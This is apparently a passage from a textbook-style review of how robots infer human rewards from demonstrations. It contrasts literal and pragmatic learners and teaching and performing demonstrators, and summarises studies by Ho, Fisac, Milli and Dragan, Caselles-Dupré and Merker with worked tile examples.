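Only 5 of the 40 people without guidance chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of 40 with guidance. In every task, guidance also reduced uncertainty, measured as the share of possible reward weights that the demonstrations failed to exclude, but people remained far from the best possible result. Some assumed that the longest path was the most informative, and others started too close to the target. With ten people per group in each task, the improvement in any single task is uncertain, and the paper's text and table differ on which task's improvement was statistically significant.

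Ho and colleagues found that people adapt their behaviour sensibly when they teach. These results seem to contradict that finding, partly because the two studies set different standards. Ho and colleagues compared how people act when showing a task with how they act when simply doing it, whereas Cakmak and Lopes compared people with the best possible teacher. Cakmak and Lopes' participants also controlled only the starting point, so they could not wander over safe ground or circle back as Ho and colleagues' participants did. Ho and colleagues' participants had just played as learners too, which may have helped them see what a learner would need to know.

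More recent work suggests that training can help people teach robots. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) trained novices to teach a robot simple movements, using algorithms to choose the training examples. The novices' teaching ability, measured by how accurately the robot learned the skill, improved by an average of 78.83% with training, and by 63.69% when they taught skills the training had not covered.

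*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Guidance improved novices' demonstrations both in tasks they had practised and in new ones, and the robots' learning improved most in long tasks. The paper leaves more complex tasks for future work.

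## How a learner should read a demonstration meant to teach

A teacher who does something odd to make a point depends on the learner to see the point. Suppose a woman wants to show a robot that blue floor tiles are safe. She steps onto one, circles twice on it and walks on. Before watching her, the robot assigns a 45% probability to blue tiles being safe, 45% to their being dangerous and 10% to their being rewarding to step on. It expects someone who is just crossing the room to circle on a blue tile 70% of the time if blue is rewarding, 2% of the time if it is safe and 0.1% of the time if it is dangerous. If the robot assumes she is just crossing the room, it becomes 88% sure that blue tiles are rewarding, and it may go out of its way to stand on them.

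If the robot knows that she is teaching, the same circles suggest that blue is safe. If teachers circle a safe tile 66% of the time, a figure derived below, the robot is 75% sure that blue is safe, even if every teacher with a rewarding tile to show would circle that tile.

The robot that misreads her is a *literal* learner, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, whereas a *pragmatic* learner assumes that the demonstrator is trying to teach. The distinction comes from the study of language, and Ho and colleagues illustrate it with a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the fridge. Taken literally, this could be true even if the friend ate all of it. The listener expects some to be left, because a friend who had finished the pizza and wanted to be informative would have said so.

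### Two demonstrators and two learners

A demonstrator can perform or teach, and a learner can be literal or pragmatic, which gives four pairings. To compare them, suppose demonstrator and learner both know that blue tiles are equally likely to be safe or dangerous and are never rewarding. The woman can walk round a blue tile, cross it once or circle on it. When she teaches, she follows the rule from the previous section with $\alpha = 5$, so she strongly favours the path that would best inform a literal learner.

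| What she does | Performing, blue dangerous | Performing, blue safe | Literal learner's belief in "safe" | Teaching, blue dangerous | Teaching, blue safe | Pragmatic learner's belief in "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks round | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Crosses once | 0.099 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.996 |
| Circles | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.95 | almost 0 | 0.66 | almost 1 |

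Both learners understand the circling here. The pragmatic one gains most when the teacher walks round the tile. People who are just crossing the room often walk round it even when blue is safe, so the literal learner is only 64% sure that blue is dangerous. A teacher would almost certainly have stepped on the tile if it were safe, so the pragmatic learner is more than 99% sure. The pragmatic learner can learn from what the teacher leaves out, which the robot watching the cleaner in the flat could not do.

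The same inference goes badly wrong if she was only doing the task, not teaching. She will walk round a safe tile half the time for no reason, and the pragmatic learner will then be almost certain that the tile is dangerous.

### Settling on a convention

The pragmatic learner in the table assumes that the teacher expects a literal learner. The teacher could instead expect a pragmatic learner, the learner could allow for that, and so on without end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) avoids this regress by looking for an equilibrium, in which the human's rule for acting and the robot's rule for interpreting her actions are each right given the other.

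They work with CIRL, the cooperative game from the previous section in which only the human knows the shared reward. If her objective is $\theta$ and the robot's current belief is $b$, the two rules are

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R;\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R;\theta)\big), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R;\theta)\, b(\theta).$$

The left-hand formula is a Boltzmann choice between her actions $a_H$, given the state $s$ and the robot's action $a_R$. The right-hand one is Bayes' rule, which gives the robot's new belief $b'$. $Q$, the result the pair can expect, links the two formulas. It depends on how helpful the robot will be later, which depends on how the robot will interpret her actions. That interpretation in turn depends on $Q$, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

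The test takes place in a simulated kitchen. Soup and salad both need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. The human wants soup, and the robot starts out believing she wants salad. At one point she waits. A literal robot assumes she acts as though the robot already knew which recipe she wanted, and it fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so she must want soup. The two robots see the same actions and differ only in how they interpret them.

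With four recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time at the equilibrium, compared with 46% under standard IRL. When the human was noisier, with $\beta = 1$, the rates fell to 29% and 24%, because nearly random behaviour carries little information. The simulated human always followed the rule that the robot assumed.

Real people would need a lot of common knowledge to do the same: facts that each side knows and knows the other knows. The robot has to know which objectives are possible, how closely the human's choices track their value, and that she is taking its beliefs into account. The human has to know what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume she can compute this or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as noise.

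Even then there may be several equilibria. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for red works, but so does pressing red for blue, as long as both sides expect it. People tend to converge on the more obvious convention, which game theorists call a focal point. The researchers leave giving robots this ability to future work.

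The blue tile has this problem once rewarding tiles are possible again. Crossing once could mean "safe" and circling "rewarding", or the other way round. If the woman knows that the robot allows for rewarding tiles, she will expect circles to mislead it and will cross once to show that blue is safe. A pragmatic robot that assumes she knows this will be more than 99.9% sure that a circled tile is rewarding, so its mistake will be worse than the literal robot's. At the start of this section, the pragmatic robot got the right answer because it assumed she was thinking of tiles only as safe or dangerous. The people who circled on coloured tiles in Ho and colleagues' experiment had good reason to think that way, because they had just played a game in which no coloured tile ever earned points.

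### Mistaking one kind of demonstrator for the other

A robot often won't know whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong guess is worse. They write $U(H, R)$ for the payoff that human $H$ and robot $R$ share, and prove that

$$U(\text{teach}, \text{prag}) \ge U(\text{teach}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{perform}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{perform}, \text{prag}).$$

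The proof takes three steps, one for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with one.
2. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the result is at least as good as when the human ignores it.
3. The literal robot is by definition the best response to a performer.

This holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as they do no worse than they would by performing. So the pair never does better when the learner reads a performer as a teacher than when it reads a teacher as a performer.

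Suppose the robot gains 1 by cutting across a blue tile that is safe and loses 9 if it is dangerous, so that it should cross only when it is more than 90% sure. With the probabilities above, its average gain is:

| | Person performing | Person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic robot | −0.20 | 0.49 |

The pragmatic robot does worse because some people carelessly cross a dangerous blue tile, and it interprets each crossing as a deliberate lesson that blue is safe. The literal robot doesn't conclude that blue is safe until it sees someone circle.

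The theorem ranks the four results, but which robot to build also depends on what share of people are teaching. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if that share is more than about 56%.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, counting how often the robot picked the true reward from the eight possible ones. As predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with performers than the literal robot did with teachers. When people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot should have done better in theory, but the literal robot did at least as well. The literal robot's lead was not statistically significant.

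When simulated teachers followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal robot, so the real teachers must have departed from the model. One departure was that they did not always teach. For only 70% of the people asked to teach, the teaching model described their behavior better than the performing model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest performed, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot's accuracy was also 90% when each simulated person could switch between teaching and performing from step to step, at rates fitted to individuals.

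This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot at 90% would still have beaten the literal one. People must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and these hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. The pragmatic robot draws strong conclusions from small details of behaviour, which makes it both efficient and fragile.

A model that predicts teachers' actions better does not always help a robot learn from them. When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions far better than either pure model, the robot's accuracy did not improve. They also constructed a small case in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring what lies behind it. A version of that case with tiles has nine recordings. Blue is dangerous in three of them, and the person walks round it twice and crosses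 it once. Blue is safe in the other six, and the person crosses it twice and walks round it four times. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives crossing the same probability whether blue is safe or dangerous, so a learner with equal priors is 50% sure that blue is safe after seeing one crossing. A model that overstates how often people cross safe tiles can make the learner 67% sure, which matches the recordings, where two of the three crossings were on safe tiles.

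The less accurate model leads to the better inference here because its error happens to cancel an error in the learner's prior. The learner assumed that safe and dangerous tiles were equally common, but safe tiles were twice as common. With the right prior, the accurate model would also give 67%. But a designer who has only an approximate model can't count on better predictions leading to better inferences, as the earlier experiments with learned planners also showed.

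### When teacher and learner are both programs

When the teacher and learner are both programs, designers can choose the model each one follows, which makes it easier to measure what each contributes. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used two simulated robot arms and three coloured blocks. There were 35 possible goals, such as putting two blocks close together or building a pyramid. A demonstration can achieve two goals at once. For example, moving the blue block next to the red one may also bring it close to the green one.

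The naive teacher learned only to reach every goal. The pedagogical teacher received an extra reward during training whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements, so it learned to choose movements that pointed to a single goal. In situations where two goals could be confused, 9% of the pedagogical teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64% of the naive teacher's.

The learner watched a demonstration and guessed the goal by calculating how probable the teacher's movements would be under its own policy for each goal. The teacher told it whether the guess was right, and it then practised by itself. The pragmatic version of the learner also earned an extra reward when it could recognise its own goals from its movements. As its policies for different goals grew more distinct, it became better at telling the teacher's goals apart.

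| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Combined score, 100 per goal | Combined score, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The combined score multiplies the two rates. With 100 demonstrations per goal, it fell from 0.62 to 0.52 when only the learner adapted, and to 0.31 when only the teacher did. With 1,000, the differences were much smaller because the learner had enough examples to resolve most of the ambiguity.

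Unlike the human data, these results show no penalty for pairing a pragmatic learner with someone who isn't teaching, because this learner never assumes that it is being taught. It became better at recognising goals in general, which helps with any teacher, and it infers nothing from what the teacher chose not to do. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that neither program had a model of the other, and suggest adding one. By Milli and Dragan's ranking, that could improve results further with a real teacher but would also bring back the risk of a penalty with someone who isn't teaching.

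### Recognising a lesson

A learner can keep both readings open. Ho and colleagues describe an observer who is unsure whether a demonstrator means to communicate, and who infers this along with everything else. In the example with safe and dangerous tiles, suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the woman is teaching or performing. If she circles, it becomes about 97% sure that she is teaching, because performers almost never do that. If she walks round the tile, it puts the chance that she is teaching at 42% and the chance that blue is safe at 21%, which is between the literal learner's 36% and the pragmatic learner's 0.5%. If she crosses the tile once, it becomes 89% sure that blue is safe, just short of the 90% it needs to follow her.

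People seem to use a similar test. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, propose that we expect a communicative movement to reveal quickly that it has no purpose in the outside world. A movement should therefore look communicative if someone acting on the world would be unlikely to make it, especially if it is repetitive. They found support for this in several kinds of experiment, both in market-integrated communities and in others. Circling a tile twice fits this description well, because the person ends up where she started. The test can fail for a robot that considers that tiles might be rewarding, because it can then explain the circles as a way to collect reward.

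A biased choice of examples can also be a clue. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a toy task in which a tutor draws two balls from a bucket of mostly purple ones, although only orange and pink balls achieve anything. If the tutor's draws are improbable five times in a row, the learner concludes that the tutor is avoiding purple balls because they are useless. This inference helped the learner when the tutor was pedagogical. But any competent performer would also avoid purple balls, so the clue shows that the tutor chose deliberately but not that it meant to teach.

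Human teachers usually give children more direct signals. *Pedagogical cues and action complexity affect transmission of information in two-year-old children* (Bazhydai, Silverstein and colleagues, 2018) lists words that explicitly signal teaching, direct eye contact and the special way adults speak to children. It also cites work arguing that children can learn from intentional communication without these signals.

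Infants can recognise communication even between strangers who use no language. Tauzin and Gergely (2018), in *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, showed 13-month-olds two unfamiliar agents that took turns producing sequences of tones. When the sequences varied, the infants inferred that the agent who knew something relevant to the other's goal had passed it on. They did not infer this when the agents exchanged identical sequences, which can't carry new information, or when there was no change worth reporting. Repetition can still reveal that somebody means to communicate, as the repeated movement did in the other study, even though a fully predictable exchange conveys nothing new.

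A robot could look for eye contact, listen for "watch this", and take turns. Such signals would help it tell whether the person is teaching at all, which is the question Milli and Dragan raise, but would not help with the ways real teachers depart from the model. People apparently cope with those departures better than the pragmatic robot did. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues showed observers recordings of people performing or teaching, and told them either that the demonstrator meant to communicate or that the demonstrator did not. Observers learned more when the demonstrator had been teaching, and also when they interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

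### Asking for another demonstration

Instead of guessing what a demonstration meant, a robot can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

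$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much it matters to the person, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behaviour, so indifference and inattention look the same.

The robot looks for features that varied a lot between demonstrations. It judges this by comparing each feature's variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not pursue the feature. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. When it fits the reward, it relies on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

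In simulation, the robot generally learned the reward faster from a few targeted demonstrations than from demonstrations of randomly chosen features. The simulated people always did exactly what the robot asked, so Merker and colleagues also recruited 12 volunteers to guide a real robot arm by hand. Each volunteer gave new demonstrations after three kinds of request. The robot either asked without comment, first moved the cup to show what it had learned, or named the unclear feature, which it always did correctly in this study. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how the learned reward changed, as a share of the range between the worst and best test trajectories.

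| Request | Change, method as designed |
|---|---|
| No comment | −0.018 |
| Robot shows what it has learned | −0.016 |
| Robot names the unclear feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature gave a significantly better reward, though only by about 2% of the range. Language could have produced this gain by improving the demonstrations or by telling the learner how to use them, and Merker and colleagues separated these two effects. When the learner pooled the old and new demonstrations with equal weight, those that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it gave the new demonstrations extra weight on the unclear feature, whichever of the three kinds of request they followed, the results no longer differed significantly between requests.

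Most of the measured gain therefore came from the weighting. New demonstrations alone did not help, whichever request preceded them. The explanation mainly justified the weighting, because only a robot that has asked about the laptop has good reason to read the next demonstration as an answer. The explanation thus provides the common knowledge that a pragmatic learner otherwise has to assume.

The explanation did change what people showed. They let the other features vary more, and most reported focusing on the named one. People who had only watched the robot's attempt often misjudged what was wrong with it. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from this change. All of them had heard beforehand that all four features mattered, which would have reduced the effect of naming one. They did not find the task easier with an explanation. Five preferred the explanation,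 and five preferred to watch the robot's attempt.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations. This would also help the robot that is unsure about the blue tile. If it asks only for another demonstration involving blue, the woman may circle again, and a literal learner will take that as more evidence of a reward. If it asks whether she likes stepping on blue tiles or just doesn't mind, she can tell it.
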